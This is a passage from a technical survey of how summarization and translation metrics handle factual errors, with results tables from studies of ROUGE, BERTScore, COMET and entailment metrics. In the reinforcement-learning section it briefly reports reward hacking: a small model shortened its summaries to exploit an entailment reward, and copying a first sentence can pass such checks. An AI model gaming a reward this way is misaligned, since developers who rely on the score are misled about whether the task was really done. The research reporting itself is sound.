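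PARENT also doesn't check how the table's words fit together. The full table lists Skokie as Dahlquist's place of death, so a candidate containing "born in Skokie" gets full 1-gram credit for both "born" and "Skokie". Paraphrases of the table get no credit in this version, and the method needs a source that is close to plain text. *ToTTo* (2020) later modified PARENT for tables with highlighted cells, so that table recall counts only those cells.

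Despite these limits, PARENT correlated with human judgments much better than BLEU or ROUGE did. Dhingra and colleagues had workers compare pairs of texts for naturalness, faithfulness and informativeness, then turned the workers' choices into a score for each system. Across four kinds of system, the correlation with these scores was 0.52 for ROUGE, 0.55 for BLEU and 0.91 for PARENT. Across 13 settings of a single model, the correlations were −0.59, 0.41 and 0.76 respectively, so a developer who tuned that model by ROUGE would have tended to pick the worse settings.

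PARENT's advantage was much smaller on WebNLG, a dataset whose references people wrote specifically to describe the data. BLEU's average correlation with human ratings there was 0.82, compared with 0.85 for PARENT's other version. PARENT was also weak on individual texts, agreeing with the workers' choice between two WikiBio texts only about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

### Choosing and training systems by faithfulness

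If the references contain unsupported content, a more faithful system should match them less well. Maynez and colleagues observed this when they chose among the four systems' summaries of each article using an entailment model, which estimates whether one text follows from another. Compared with always using the best system, choosing this way raised the share of faithful summaries from 26.9% to 31.5% but lowered ROUGE-1 from 38.4 to 35.9 (on a scale of 0 to 100).

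This drop does not clearly show that ROUGE and faithfulness conflict. The other three systems had ROUGE-1 scores of only 30 to 32, so almost any method that sometimes chose their summaries would have lowered the average. After Maynez and colleagues fine-tuned the entailment model on their human labels, it selected slightly more faithful summaries (31.7%) with a ROUGE-1 of 37.3.

Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) trained a system directly for faithfulness in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*. They started with an 11-billion-parameter model trained on XSum's references, then gave it a higher reward for summaries that an entailment model classified as supported by the article. A penalty kept it from drifting too far from the original model. The table includes versions with a weak and a strong penalty. Human raters also answered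 yes or no on whether each of 100 summaries was fully supported and whether it was salient, meaning that it covered what mattered.

| | Entailment score | ROUGE-1 | Length (tokens) | Raters: supported | Raters: salient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.9% | 45.3 | 21.7 | 27.3% | 61.6% |
| Strong penalty | 83.2% | 44.8 | 20.1 | 39.0% | 70.6% |
| Weak penalty | 94.7% | 41.8 | 17.7 | 56.6% | 78.0% |
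| XSum references | – | – | – | 23.6% | 62.6% |

ROUGE-1 ranks the three models in the opposite order to the raters, so a developer who relied on it would have kept the original model. The raters also found the references less well supported than any of the models' summaries.

The rise in the entailment score from 63.9% to 94.7% overstates the improvement, because the same entailment model provided both the reward and the score. Raters found only 56.6% of the final summaries fully supported, though that is twice the original share. A separate question-answering metric also improved, from 41.1 to 54.8.

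Removing unsupported content was not the only cause of the fall in ROUGE-1. The summaries also became shorter, and the share of their words that came from the article rose from 69% to 75%. Roit and colleagues examined 60 cases in which the entailment verdict changed during training, nearly always from unsupported to supported. In 27 of them, the model had dropped a detail, such as the place or time of an event. A much smaller model exploited the reward by making its summaries half as long as the references. Maynez and colleagues had warned of a similar loophole, in which a system passes any entailment check by copying the article's first sentence.

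The size of the trade-off also depends on the training method and the data. The version with the strong penalty gained 19 points on the entailment score and lost only half a point of ROUGE-1. On a dataset of Reddit posts, the weak penalty raised the entailment score from 94.1% to 99.4% with almost no change in ROUGE-1, though the entailment score had little room to improve. When Cao and colleagues penalized their XSum model for entities that their classifier labeled false, the share of entities labeled true rose from 82.8% to 92.5%, and ROUGE-1 fell from 45.1 to 43.0.

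### Reference quality since 2025

XSum is an extreme case, and recent results for other summarization datasets are more favorable to human references. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared the references of five datasets with summaries by five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Human raters ranked the reference above a given model's summary 66% to 90% of the time, and rated the references higher for faithfulness.

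Liu and colleagues also used four automatic methods to check each summary's claims. When the methods had only the source to check against, the references scored 0.80 to 0.85 on four of the datasets, about 0.06 above the models' average. On the fifth, SciNews, which pairs research papers with summaries for the general public, the references scored 0.69 and the models averaged 0.74. The references' scores recovered once the methods could also search the web, which suggests that their writers had mostly added true background. Even at 0.85, the methods found no support in the source for roughly 15% of the claims, although some of these will be mistakes by the methods.

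Human reference translations no longer outrank the best machine translations. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) analyzed the yearly evaluations of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), in which annotators mark errors in both human references and machine output. The reference ranked first for five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023 but for none of the three in 2024. Annotators marked at least one error in 19% to 87% of reference segments, depending on the language pair, though many of these errors were in style or fluency rather than meaning.

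Kim and colleagues took 288 English-to-German segments, each with two human translations, at least one of which had no marked errors. They scored that error-free translation using the other as the reference. Its average score on chrF, which counts shared character sequences, was 59.9 when the reference was also error-free and 52.2 when the reference had marked errors. Part of this gap is probably because the segments with flawed references were harder to translate, since a metric that ignores the reference also gave lower scores on those segments.

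Some researchers now replace the original references. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) used summaries by large language models as references, partly because earlier work had found that people often preferred them to summaries by freelance writers. This can remove the oddities of a dataset like XSum, but each new reference is still only one possible selection of the facts and may also contain a hallucination.

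Another option is to keep the reference and add a comparison with the source, as PARENT does for tables. *Mitigating the Impact of Reference Quality on Evaluation of Summarization Systems* (Gigant, Guinaudeau and colleagues, 2024) scores summaries by how many of the source's important n-grams they contain. Combining this score with ROUGE-1 raised the correlation with human ratings of relevance on SummEval from 0.59 to 0.80. It also made ROUGE-1 less sensitive to replacing references with random sentences from the source. But the ratings measured relevance, not faithfulness, and a false summary that rearranges the source's important words could still score well on both metrics.

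## Tests of overlap and embedding metrics on factual errors

Overlap metrics can miss a false statement because of how they count matching words and because references have gaps. How often they miss one depends on the errors that systems make. Researchers have measured this by inserting errors into good summaries, examining which words match, and comparing scores with human labels. Most tested overlap metrics alongside newer metrics that compare meanings, of which BERTScore is the best known.

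### How BERTScore works

*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore et al., 2019) replaced exact word matching with a graded measure of similarity. A language model such as BERT turns each token (a word or a piece of a word) into a vector, which is a list of numbers. These vectors are contextual, meaning they also depend on the rest of the sentence, so "bank" gets one vector next to "river" and another next to "loan". The similarity of two tokens is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way.

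BERTScore pairs every token with the most similar token in the other text. This matching is "greedy", because a token takes its best partner even if another token already has the same one. Write xᵢ for the vectors of the reference's r tokens and yⱼ for those of the candidate's c tokens:

Recall = Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ) ÷ r

Precision = Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ) ÷ c

F1 combines the two as before. If the cosine were 1 for identical words and 0 for all others, these formulas would give ROUGE-1 without the cap on repeated words. Users can give rare tokens more weight. Unrelated sentences get fairly high cosines, so Zhang and colleagues offer a rescaled version, (score − b) ÷ (1 − b), where b is the average score of a million random sentence pairs. Rescaling makes the numbers easier to read but doesn't change any ranking.

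Graded matching helps with paraphrase. For the reference "people like foreign cars", BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars", while BERTScore can match "imported" with "foreign". On German-to-English translations, BERTScore's rank correlation with human ratings of single sentences was 0.55, against 0.42 for BLEU. BERTScore's reputation comes from results like this one, and *COMPASS* (2026), a paper on a framework for AI agents, still describes the metric as much closer to human judgment than BLEU or ROUGE. But these ratings measure overall quality, and most translations differ in many ways besides their factual errors.

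Contextual vectors also carry some information about word order. Zhang and colleagues tested this on pairs of questions in which swapping words can change the meaning, such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". BERTScore separated true paraphrases from false ones with an AUROC of 0.69, while ROUGE-L and BLEU were close to chance at 0.54 and 0.53. A BERT model trained on similar pairs reached 0.83, so a model can learn to detect these changes in meaning more reliably than BERTScore does.

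### Why a wrong date can still match well

Suppose a ten-word reference gives 2019 as the year the FDA approved the Ebola vaccine, and a candidate is identical except that it has 2021. If the cosine between "2021" and "2019" is 0.9 and the other nine words match perfectly, BERTScore's precision is (9 + 0.9) ÷ 10, or 0.99. ROUGE-1 would be 0.90. A candidate with the right year but "authorized" instead of "approved" would also get a BERTScore precision of 0.99 if those two words had a cosine of 0.9. BERTScore would rank the true sentence higher only if the cosine between "authorized" and "approved" were higher than the cosine between "2021" and "2019".

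There is little reason to expect BERT embeddings to distinguish a plausible factual error from the correct word. BERT learns to predict hidden words from their context, so words that fit the same contexts tend to end up with similar vectors. "Monday" and "Tuesday" fit nearly all the same sentences, as do "increased" and "decreased" or the names of two politicians. A plausible error is the same type of word as the correct one, so their vectors tend to be similar too.

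Zhang and colleagues found such cases when they ranked 560 German-to-English translations from most to least similar to their references. The table shows where three of the translations rank by human judgment and by each of the two metrics, with 1 as the best.

| Reference | Translation | Humans | BERTScore | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the German language" | "English" | 558 | 131 | 313 |
| "Monday night" | "the night of Tuesday" | 413 | 135 | 55 |
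| "about 5ft 11in tall" | "about 1,80 metres in size" | 124 | 551 | 528 |

Human raters ranked the sentence about German nearly last, but BERTScore put it in the top quarter. BLEU ranked it lower, though probably because the translation also reworded much of the rest ("major hurdle" for "big obstacle"). The last row shows the opposite fault. The two heights are almost the same, but neither metric can convert units. Zhang and colleagues picked these examples because the rankings disagreed strongly, so the examples show what can go wrong but not how often.

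### Metrics trained on human ratings

Developers can train a model to predict human ratings instead of using a fixed formula. BLEURT does this for generated text in general. According to *TRUE* (2022), a large comparison of metrics for factual consistency, BLEURT is BERT trained further on synthetic examples and then fine-tuned on human judgments. COMET predicts ratings for translations. It encodes the source sentence, the candidate and the reference with a multilingual language model, combines the results into a single vector and predicts a rating from it. COMET therefore uses the source, which BLEU and BERTScore normally do not.

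A trained metric can still overlook errors that were rare in its training data or that raters seldom punished. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, searched for such blind spots by using COMET to select translations. For each sentence they sampled 100 translations from a system and scored each one with the others standing in for references. They kept the translation h with the highest average:

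Average score of h = Σ COMET(source, h, h′) ÷ 100, summed over the sampled translations h′

If COMET barely responds to a type of error, a translation with that error can get the highest score. In one German source sentence, a musician called Green left a band in 1970. The translation with the best COMET average gave the year as 1980, although most samples of such sentences had the correct number.

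Amrhein and Sennrich repeated this for about 1,000 sentences in each direction between English and German and checked the numbers by hand. When they used BLEU to select translations, 4.4% of the numbers were wrong, compared with 7.2% for the 2020 version of COMET and 16.6% for the 2021 version. The 2021 version was trained on more detailed error annotations, so better human data alone did not fix the problem.

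They also altered single words in a translation and recorded how far COMET's score fell. The table shows the results when two human translations served as references, which is close to how people normally use COMET.

| What they replaced | German to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| One number | −0.11 | −0.08 |
| One person's name or other named entity | −0.21 | −0.17 |
| One ordinary noun | −0.50 | −0.51 |
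| The whole sentence, with an unrelated one | −1.91 | −2.06 |

COMET is four to six times less sensitive to a wrong number than to a wrong noun. Ordinary variation between translations can easily hide the small drop in score that a wrong number causes. In a version of the test that used sampled translations as references, a wrong number lowered the score by 0.04 to 0.06, while the scores of two human translations of the same sentence differed by 0.11 on average. BLEU, by contrast, was more sensitive to changed numbers and names than to changed nouns.

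Earlier evidence was more favorable to COMET. In a 2021 evaluation at the Conference on Machine Translation, it mostly scored a correct human translation higher than a copy with swapped numbers. The results are compatible because COMET can often score the correct text higher when a number is the only difference, but in practice a translation with the right number may have a clumsy phrase elsewhere that lowers its score more than a wrong number would.

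Amrhein and Sennrich then tried to repair COMET by adding about 61,000 examples to its 640,000 training examples. The added examples contained altered numbers and names and had their ratings lowered to match. With the largest reduction in ratings, the new model was more sensitive to several of these errors than to the same errors in nouns. But its scores still changed too little when a single digit was altered, and it selected translations with mismatched numbers more often than BLEU did. Amrhein and Sennrich suspect that the underlying language model gives numbers and rare names very similar vectors, which fine-tuning may not undo. They tested only one metric and two languages, so the exact figures may not hold for other learned metrics or for later versions of COMET.

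### Errors inserted on purpose

Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2020), in *GO FIGURE*, applied the same idea of controlled changes to summaries. They proposed five conditions that a valid metric of factual consistency should meet:

- Boundedness: scores fall between those of a clearly bad and a clearly good summary, so that there is something to compare them with.
- Sensitivity: the score falls as the number of factual errors rises.
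- Robustness: this holds for different types of error.
- Generality: it also holds for different kinds of text.
- Human correlation: the scores agree with human judgments of factuality.

The test of the first four used 500 human summaries from each of three datasets: XSum, CNN/DailyMail (whose news summaries are longer) and SAMSum (written dialogues). A program found the names, verbs and adjectives in each summary and inserted up to one, two or three errors. For "entity" errors, it swapped a name for another of the same type, taken from the same article or from elsewhere in the dataset, or changed "she" to "he". For the other errors, it negated a verb or replaced an adjective with its opposite. For example, "Charlotte Thomson bought old toilet block" became "Charlotte Thomson did not buy old toilet block".

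Gabriel and colleagues scored the altered summaries against the source article, so gaps in a reference could not affect the result. The table shows the average scores on XSum, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human summary, unchanged | 10.61 | 2.56 | 9.32 | 83.76 |
| With up to three entity errors | 10.33 | 2.49 | 9.10 | 83.21 |
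| With up to three other errors | 10.92 | 2.52 | 9.55 | 83.26 |
| Random summary of another article | 5.44 | 0.39 | 4.94 | 80.08 |

ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L rose as Gabriel and colleagues added more negations and reversed adjectives. This is probably because "did not buy" has two more words than "bought", and a long article almost certainly contains "did" and "not". At a ROUGE-1 of about 0.11, only about 5% of the added words have to match for F1 to rise. ROUGE-1 also rose slightly on CNN/DailyMail, from 14.33 to 14.38, but fell on the dialogues. Gabriel and colleagues concluded that ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L are not always valid measures of factuality.

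ROUGE-2 and BERTScore fell with both groups of errors on all three datasets, as they should, but only slightly. Up to three entity errors lowered BERTScore by 0.55 points, about 15% of the distance between the correct summary and a random one. The equivalent drop for ROUGE-2 was 3%. Shifts of that size can be detected in an average over 500 summaries, but not by a developer who has one summary and no corrected version to compare it with. Gabriel and colleagues report correlations of −1.00 between BERTScore and the number of errors, but each correlation rests on three averages, one for each level of error, and any steady decline would produce a value near −1.

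Gabriel and colleagues also ran a harder test, which was whether the metrics correlated with human judgments. They had summaries from T5, a pretrained language model, labeled for factual errors, mostly by a single expert. A useful metric should have a clearly negative correlation with the level of error. On 250 XSum summaries, the correlation was −0.17 for BERTScore, −0.10 for ROUGE-2, and +0.07 for both ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L. On 250 dialogue summaries, all four correlations were between −0.03 and +0.03. BERTScore had passed every test with inserted errors on the dialogues, but it was no help with T5's own errors. Inserted errors are good for exposing a bad metric because researchers can attribute a change in score to a known cause. However, a metric that passes these tests may still fail on real output, where accurate and inaccurate summaries also differ in length, topic and wording.

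### What the matching words have in common

False statements may score high because most of the matches come from words that convey little about what happened. In *Understanding the Extent to which Summarization Evaluation Metrics Measure the Information Quality*, Deutsch and Roth (2020) checked where the matches come from by tracing ROUGE-1 and BERTScore back to the individual word pairs that contribute to them.

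Deutsch and Roth used summaries from two evaluations, in 2008 and 2009, in which experts had marked every phrase that expressed a given piece of information. If a word in the candidate matches a word in the reference and both belong to phrases with the same information, the match reflects shared content. Otherwise, the two texts use the same or a similar word for different purposes. On the 2008 data, matches that reflected shared content made up an average of 25% of the ROUGE-1 score and 15% of BERTScore. The ROUGE figure is an upper limit, because they resolved every ambiguous pairing in its favor.

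BERTScore's lower share is not surprising, because it matches every token to its nearest neighbor in the other text and adds their cosine similarity to the total, even when the token has no real counterpart.

In a second analysis, Deutsch and Roth sorted the matches by grammar. They counted matching nouns, names, verbs, numbers and similar words as signs of a shared topic. They counted a match as a sign of shared information only when a verb matched together with its subject or object. The table gives the percentage of each score that comes from each group. The groups overlap, so the columns do not add up to 100.

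| | ROUGE-1, 2008 data | BERTScore, 2008 data | ROUGE-1, CNN/DailyMail | BERTScore, CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 70.6 | 57.9 | 75.0 | 59.2 |
| Stopwords ("the", "of") | 54.6 | 32.4 | 48.4 | 28.7 |
| Information | 2.2 | 0.9 | 6.7 | 3.2 |

The last row probably understates the shared information. If two summaries both give 2019 as the year of an approval, the match counts only toward the topic, even though a summary can get the year wrong. The expert markings do not have this problem, so 25% is the more useful figure. Both analyses still show how a hallucination can score well. A false sentence about the right people and places keeps most of the matches a true one would have, just as "Cotto is a pub near The Bakers" keeps everything except "coffee shop".

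Deutsch and Roth examined whether the metrics measure the amount of shared information, and they did not label any summary as true or false. A score based mostly on matching topic words could still correlate with accuracy if systems that stay on topic also make fewer errors. Human accuracy labels are needed to check whether it does.

### Correlation with human labels

Maynez and colleagues also used Spearman's correlation to compare automatic scores with their annotators' judgments of the faithfulness and factual correctness of the XSum summaries.

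| Metric | Text it compares the summary with | Correlation with faithfulness | Correlation with factual correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | Reference | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| ROUGE-2 | Reference | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| ROUGE-L | Reference | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| BERTScore | Reference | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Question answering | Source | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Entailment | Source | 0.43 | 0.26 |

BERTScore did no better than ROUGE-1, so allowing for synonyms did not measurably help here. The entailment model's correlation of 0.43 was about twice that of either metric, but still moderate. The question-answering method also had access to the source and did worst of all, so access alone was not enough to do well.

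The correlations for ROUGE are weak but positive, and an example from Maynez and colleagues suggests why. For the article about Zac Goldsmith, the summary "Zac Goldsmith has been chosen to contest the London mayoral election" had a ROUGE-1 of 66.7, the highest of five. Another system wrote that "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" had already been elected mayor. That summary got the first name, party and result wrong, and it scored 45.7. Badly garbled summaries do tend to lose some overlap, but 45.7 is still well above the 38.4 that the best system averaged on XSum, so the score alone would not reveal the errors.

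The results are similar when whole systems are compared. The system with the highest ROUGE-1 also produced the most faithful summaries, but among the other three, faithfulness fell as ROUGE-1 rose: the systems scoring 30.0, 30.9 and 32.3 produced 24.7%, 21.5% and 20.7% faithful summaries, respectively. BERTScore ranked the systems in the same order as ROUGE. The three systems' ROUGE scores did not differ significantly, so this is weak evidence that ROUGE conflicts with faithfulness, but the scores would not have helped a developer choose among them.

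In these results, ROUGE may have missed false statements because of how it matches words, or because most XSum references themselves contain details that the article lacks. The entailment model avoided both faults, so its advantage is hard to attribute to either.

A smaller study, Huang, Wu and Wang's *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Abstractive Summarization with Semantic-Driven Cloze Reward* (2020), found signs of the same mixed pattern. Three judges looked for errors in summaries of 100 *New York Times* articles, counting content not present in the article as a hallucination error, whether or not it was true. Summaries with such errors had slightly higher ROUGE scores than those without. Summaries that took facts out of context, or wrongly dropped or replaced part of a statement, tended to score lower. All the correlations were weak, with Pearson coefficients between −0.19 and 0.14 across three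 versions of ROUGE and three types of error.

Huang and colleagues link the reversed result to the human summaries, 21% of which also contained hallucination errors by this definition. The people who wrote these summaries had used background knowledge, for example by placing an event in Massachusetts when the article mentioned only Boston. A system that adds similar background may match such a reference better. The reversal could also be due to chance, since the difference was small and the test covered 100 articles. It is safer to conclude that ROUGE had almost no relation to hallucination in these summaries.

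### Which errors the metrics respond to

A single correlation can hide large differences between types of error. *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) therefore classifies the errors in 2,250 summaries by nine systems, five trained on CNN/DailyMail and four on XSum. Three crowd workers judged each sentence against the article, and their majority verdict agreed closely with an expert's on a sample of 201 cases (kappa 0.86).

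The classification has three main groups. Errors within a statement involve the wrong action, participants or circumstances, such as saying that a vaccine was rejected when it was approved. Errors between statements involve a pronoun that refers to the wrong person or a false order of events. The third group is content that a reader cannot check against the article, because the article doesn't mention it or because the sentence is too ungrammatical to understand.

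Pagnoni and colleagues also used partial correlations to remove the effects of the dataset and the system. In their data, 92% of the XSum summaries contained an error, compared with 43% of those from CNN/DailyMail. A metric that gave all XSum summaries lower scores would therefore correlate with factuality across the combined data, even if its scores did not separate accurate summaries from inaccurate ones within either dataset. The partial Pearson correlations were 0.10 for BLEU, 0.12 to 0.14 for the versions of ROUGE, 0.27 for BERTScore's precision and 0.20 for FactCC, an entailment model built for summaries. FactCC had a higher Spearman correlation than BERTScore, 0.30 against 0.24.

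BERTScore appears to do twice as well as ROUGE here, unlike in the study by Maynez and colleagues. But Pagnoni and colleagues computed ROUGE and BLEU against the reference and BERTScore against the source article, so some or all of BERTScore's advantage may come from using a better comparison text rather than from its vectors.

Leaving out one group of errors at a time and recalculating the correlation showed which errors each metric responds to. If the correlation drops, the metric was detecting that group. ROUGE-L's correlation came mostly from content that readers could not check against the article. Its correlation was negative for errors within a statement and low for errors between statements. BERTScore's correlation also came mostly from uncheckable content, and it responded little to errors within a statement. FactCC detected errors within a statement better than any other metric.

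This pattern is consistent with how word matching works. A fabricated clause usually adds several words that the comparison text lacks, and each one lowers precision. A contradiction may need only one wrong name or verb in a sentence that otherwise matches. Overlap metrics therefore have some chance of detecting a fabrication, particularly a long one, and much less chance of detecting a contradiction.

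### Comparing the words with the source

*TRUE* offers the clearest evidence on matching alone. It combines 11 existing datasets: five of summaries, three of dialogue, two of claims paired with evidence and one of paraphrases. Each example has a text, its source and a yes-or-no label for whether the text is faithful to that source. All the metrics, including BLEU and ROUGE, compared the text with the source instead of a human-written reference, so bad references cannot explain any poor performance by the overlap metrics.

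The table gives the average AUROC multiplied by 100, so random guessing would score 50. Token F1 is essentially ROUGE-1 F1. The averages cover nine of the eleven datasets because one of the entailment models was trained on data from the other two.

| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Token F1 | 63.8 |
| BLEU | 66.5 |
| ROUGE-L | 69.2 |
| BERTScore (precision) | 71.4 |
| BLEURT | 71.4 |
| Best single entailment model | 81.5 |
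| Ensemble of two entailment models and a question-answering method | 86.0 |

Given a random pair of texts, one supported and one unsupported, token F1 ranks them correctly slightly less than two-thirds of the time, and the best entailment model about four-fifths of the time. Overlap with the source is therefore a weak signal of faithfulness, though better than chance. BERTScore and BLEURT improve on token F1 only modestly. Using a larger language model raised BERTScore's average by only 1.3 points, compared with 4.7 for the entailment model, so BERTScore's weakness probably did not come from poor embeddings.

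Using F1 may explain part of the gap between token overlap and the other methods. A news article can have several hundred words and its summary only twenty, so the summary's recall is tiny and its F1 depends heavily on its length. Precision, which was used for BERTScore, would have been a fairer test of whether the article supports the summary's words. Labeling errors also limit how high any method can score. In a random sample of 100 examples, 10 had the wrong label. Neither problem explains the low results on datasets with short sources, such as FEVER, where the texts are claims about Wikipedia passages.

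The results also differ greatly between datasets, which the averages don't show. The next table covers six of the datasets. Its second and third columns give the average token F1 between a text and its source, from 0 to 1, and the others give the AUROC.

| Dataset | Overlap if supported | Overlap if unsupported | Token F1 | BERTScore | Entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 0.55 | 0.21 | 86.4 | 87.9 | 82.6 |
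| DialFact (dialogue) | 0.39 | 0.25 | 72.3 | 64.2 | 77.7 |
| FRANK (summaries) | 0.17 | 0.10 | 76.1 | 84.3 | 89.4 |
| Maynez and colleagues' XSum summaries | 0.08 | 0.08 | 46.2 | 62.8 | 77.9 |
| FEVER (claims) | 0.28 | 0.26 | 51.8 | 63.3 | 93.2 |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 0.94 | 0.93 | 51.1 | 77.5 | 86.4 |

On the XSum summaries that Maynez and colleagues had labeled, token F1 did slightly worse than guessing. Comparing summaries with the articles instead of the flawed references did not make word matching work, because XSum summaries are heavily reworded and faithful ones share no more words with the article than unfaithful ones do. The score of 76.1 on FRANK is much better but probably inflated, because that dataset mixes XSum summaries, which are mostly wrong and share few words with their articles, with CNN/DailyMail summaries, which are more often right and copy more. On two other sets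 that keep these sources apart, token F1 scored 51.1 for XSum and 63.8 for CNN/DailyMail. BERTScore scored 49.5 on that XSum set, no better than chance.

BEGIN is the one dataset on which counting words worked well, and both token F1 and BERTScore did better there than the entailment model. Its examples are sentences from two chatbots that had to base their replies on a Wikipedia passage averaging about 23 words. The label "unsupported" covers contradictions and hallucinations, but also replies that were off topic or so generic that they conveyed nothing from the passage. Supported replies mostly repeated the passage's wording, and unsupported ones often had little to do with it. Even a crude word count could therefore separate the two groups, whose overlap differed by 0.35, more than twice the difference on any other dataset.

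PAWS, by contrast, consists of sentence pairs built from nearly the same words, many with two names swapped, so that overlap is high whether or not the meaning is the same. Token F1 scored 51.1, little better than guessing. ROUGE-L, which takes word order into account, reached 82.2, although it had been close to guessing on the similar question pairs that Zhang and colleagues used.

Overlap with the source can therefore serve as a fast filter for a system that either quotes its source or goes off topic. When a system stays on topic but gets a date or a name wrong, its output is much more like the text in FEVER or PAWS, where counting shared words did hardly better than chance.

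## Overlap scores used to label answers as hallucinated

Overlap scores also indirectly affect research on hallucination detectors, which are programs that estimate how likely a language model's answer is to be wrong, for example by checking whether the model gives the same answer when asked again. To calculate a detector's AUROC, researchers need to know which answers are wrong, but having people check thousands of answers is expensive. So they often use a dataset of questions with short reference answers, compute ROUGE-L between each reference and the model's answer, and label the answer as hallucinated if the score falls below a cutoff. Errors in these labels change the detector's measured quality, even though the detector doesn't use the references.

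*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) describes the labeling rules in five detector papers from 2024. Four used ROUGE-L with a cutoff of 0.3 or 0.5, sometimes alongside another measure. The fifth used GPT-4 to judge whether a sentence-length answer meant the same as the expected one.

### Correct answers that fail and wrong answers that pass

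The F1 version of ROUGE-L simplifies to 2 × LCS ÷ (c + r), where LCS is the length of the longest common subsequence and c and r are the word counts of the answer and the reference. Suppose the reference is "Paris" and a model answers "The capital of France is Paris". One word matches, so the score is 2 × 1 ÷ (6 + 1), or 0.29, and a cutoff of 0.3 labels this correct answer as hallucinated. If the reference is "4 July 1776" and the answer is "4 July 1778", two words match, so the score is 2 × 2 ÷ (3 + 3), or 0.67, and the same cutoff accepts the wrong date.

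The other three examples in the table come from *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025). The answer to the third question had to name one element that a topographic map shows.

| Reference | Answer | Correct? | ROUGE-L F1 | Label at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | The capital of France is Paris | Yes | 0.29 | Hallucinated |
| 1813 | Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813 | Yes | 0.15 | Hallucinated |
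| Relief | Elevation | Yes | 0 | Hallucinated |
| 4 July 1776 | 4 July 1778 | No | 0.67 | Sound |
| 24 episodes | 23 episodes | No | 0.50 | Sound |

The first two answers fail only because they are complete sentences. If an answer contains the whole reference, LCS equals r, and the answer reaches a cutoff t only if:

c ≤ r × (2 − t) ÷ t

With a threshold of 0.3, a correct answer can be at most 5.7 times as long as the reference before it is labeled hallucinated. With a threshold of 0.5, it can be at most three times as long. For a one-word reference, the limits are five words and three words, respectively.

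### ROUGE labels compared with human labels

Janiak and colleagues tested the cutoff of 0.3 on NQ-Open (questions people typed into Google), TriviaQA and SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages, here without the passages). They prompted two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, to answer about 11,600 questions "as briefly as possible", with either no examples or five examples of very short answers. GPT-4o-mini, used as an LLM judge, compared each answer with the reference and labeled it correct, incorrect or a refusal. Refusals counted as hallucinations.

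Three people also checked 200 of Mistral's answers to NQ-Open questions, and their labels agreed well (a kappa of 0.80). The next table compares both kinds of automatic label with the human labels. Precision is the share of flagged answers that people considered hallucinated, and recall is the share of hallucinated answers that the method flagged. The table's counts do not appear in the paper, but they reproduce all its published rates.

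| Labels from | Answers flagged | Correctly flagged | Precision | Recall | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L below 0.3 | 167 | 67 | 0.40 | 0.96 | 0.14 |
| LLM judge | 91 | 67 | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.72 |

ROUGE missed only 3 of the 70 hallucinated answers but also flagged 100 of the 130 sound ones. Janiak and colleagues reported the reverse of these results in the first version of their paper, from August 2025, writing that ROUGE had high precision but missed many hallucinations. They corrected that passage in the version published in November, but the next paragraph still refers to ROUGE's "high precision".

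The figure of 0.40 probably underestimates ROUGE's precision on ordinary answers. To study ROUGE's failures, Janiak and colleagues chose the 200 answers to include many on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed. Measured against the judge's labels on all the answers produced without examples, ROUGE's average precision was 0.63 for Mistral and 0.73 for Llama. These figures may be too high, since about a quarter of the judge's flags in the human-checked sample were false alarms.

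Janiak and colleagues also compared other metrics with the judge's labels, including SummaC, which is based on entailment, and UniEval, a model trained to evaluate text. The table gives the average AUROC over the three datasets.

| Metric | Llama, no examples | Mistral, no examples | Llama, five examples | Mistral, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| UniEval | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
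| SummaC | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| BERTScore | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| BLEU | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.63 |

ROUGE did best in three of the four settings and was a close second in the fourth. It does much better here than on summaries, probably because a short reference contains little except the answer. If the reference is "Paris", for example, a match usually means that the model gave the right city.

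ROUGE therefore ranks these answers fairly well, and much of the labeling error comes from applying a fixed cutoff of 0.3 to answers of very different lengths. When Mistral answered NQ-Open questions without examples, only 7.8% of its answers passed the ROUGE cutoff, while the judge accepted 39.0%. The five examples led Llama to answer in a format closer to the references, and the two rates were then almost equal, at 28.1% and 29.2%.

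### How length bias inflates a detector's score

Noisy labels would normally make a detector look worse than it is. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, worked out the effect of label errors that are unrelated to the detector's score. Let A be the detector's true AUROC, s the share of answers labeled sound that really are sound, and h the share of answers labeled hallucinated that really are hallucinated. Their formula simplifies to:

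Measured AUROC = 0.5 + (A − 0.5) × (s + h − 1)

In the human-checked sample, s is 30/33 for ROUGE and h is 67/167, so the last factor is 0.31. A detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 would score only 0.59 against these labels. Because the factor is the same for every detector, the detectors would still rank in the correct order if the factor is positive and there is enough data.

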